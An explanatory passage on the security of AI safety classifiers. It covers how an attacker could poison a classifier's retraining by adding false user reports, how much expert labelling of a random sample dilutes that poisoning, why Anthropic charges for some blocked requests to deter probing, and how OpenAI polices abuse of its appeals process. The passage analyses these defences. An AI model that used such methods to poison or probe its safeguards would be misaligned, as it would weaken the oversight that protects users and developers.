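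Corrupting the training data is a more serious risk. Suppose a company retrains its classifier on users' reports without checking them. If an attacker adds 50 false reports to the 500 genuine appeals, she supplies 9% of the new examples. If the company instead has experts label a random sample of all its blocks, her 50 requests are only about 0.1% of the pool, and the experts would probably label them correctly.

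Anthropic also tries to make probing more expensive by charging for some blocked requests, even when the model produced no output, to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to blocks for biology, distillation and the development of leading AI models, which Anthropic described in September as the categories with its lowest false positive rates. Cybersecurity is exempt, which implies that Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are wrong more often. Charging for cybersecurity blocks would deter some attackers, but it would also bill more defenders for requests blocked by mistake.

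OpenAI warns that it may act against users who misuse its complaints process, such as by "submitting manifestly unfounded notices". It would need to apply that rule sparingly to security work, because an analyst who appeals three times over the same malware sample could be probing the classifier or just trying to finish her investigation.
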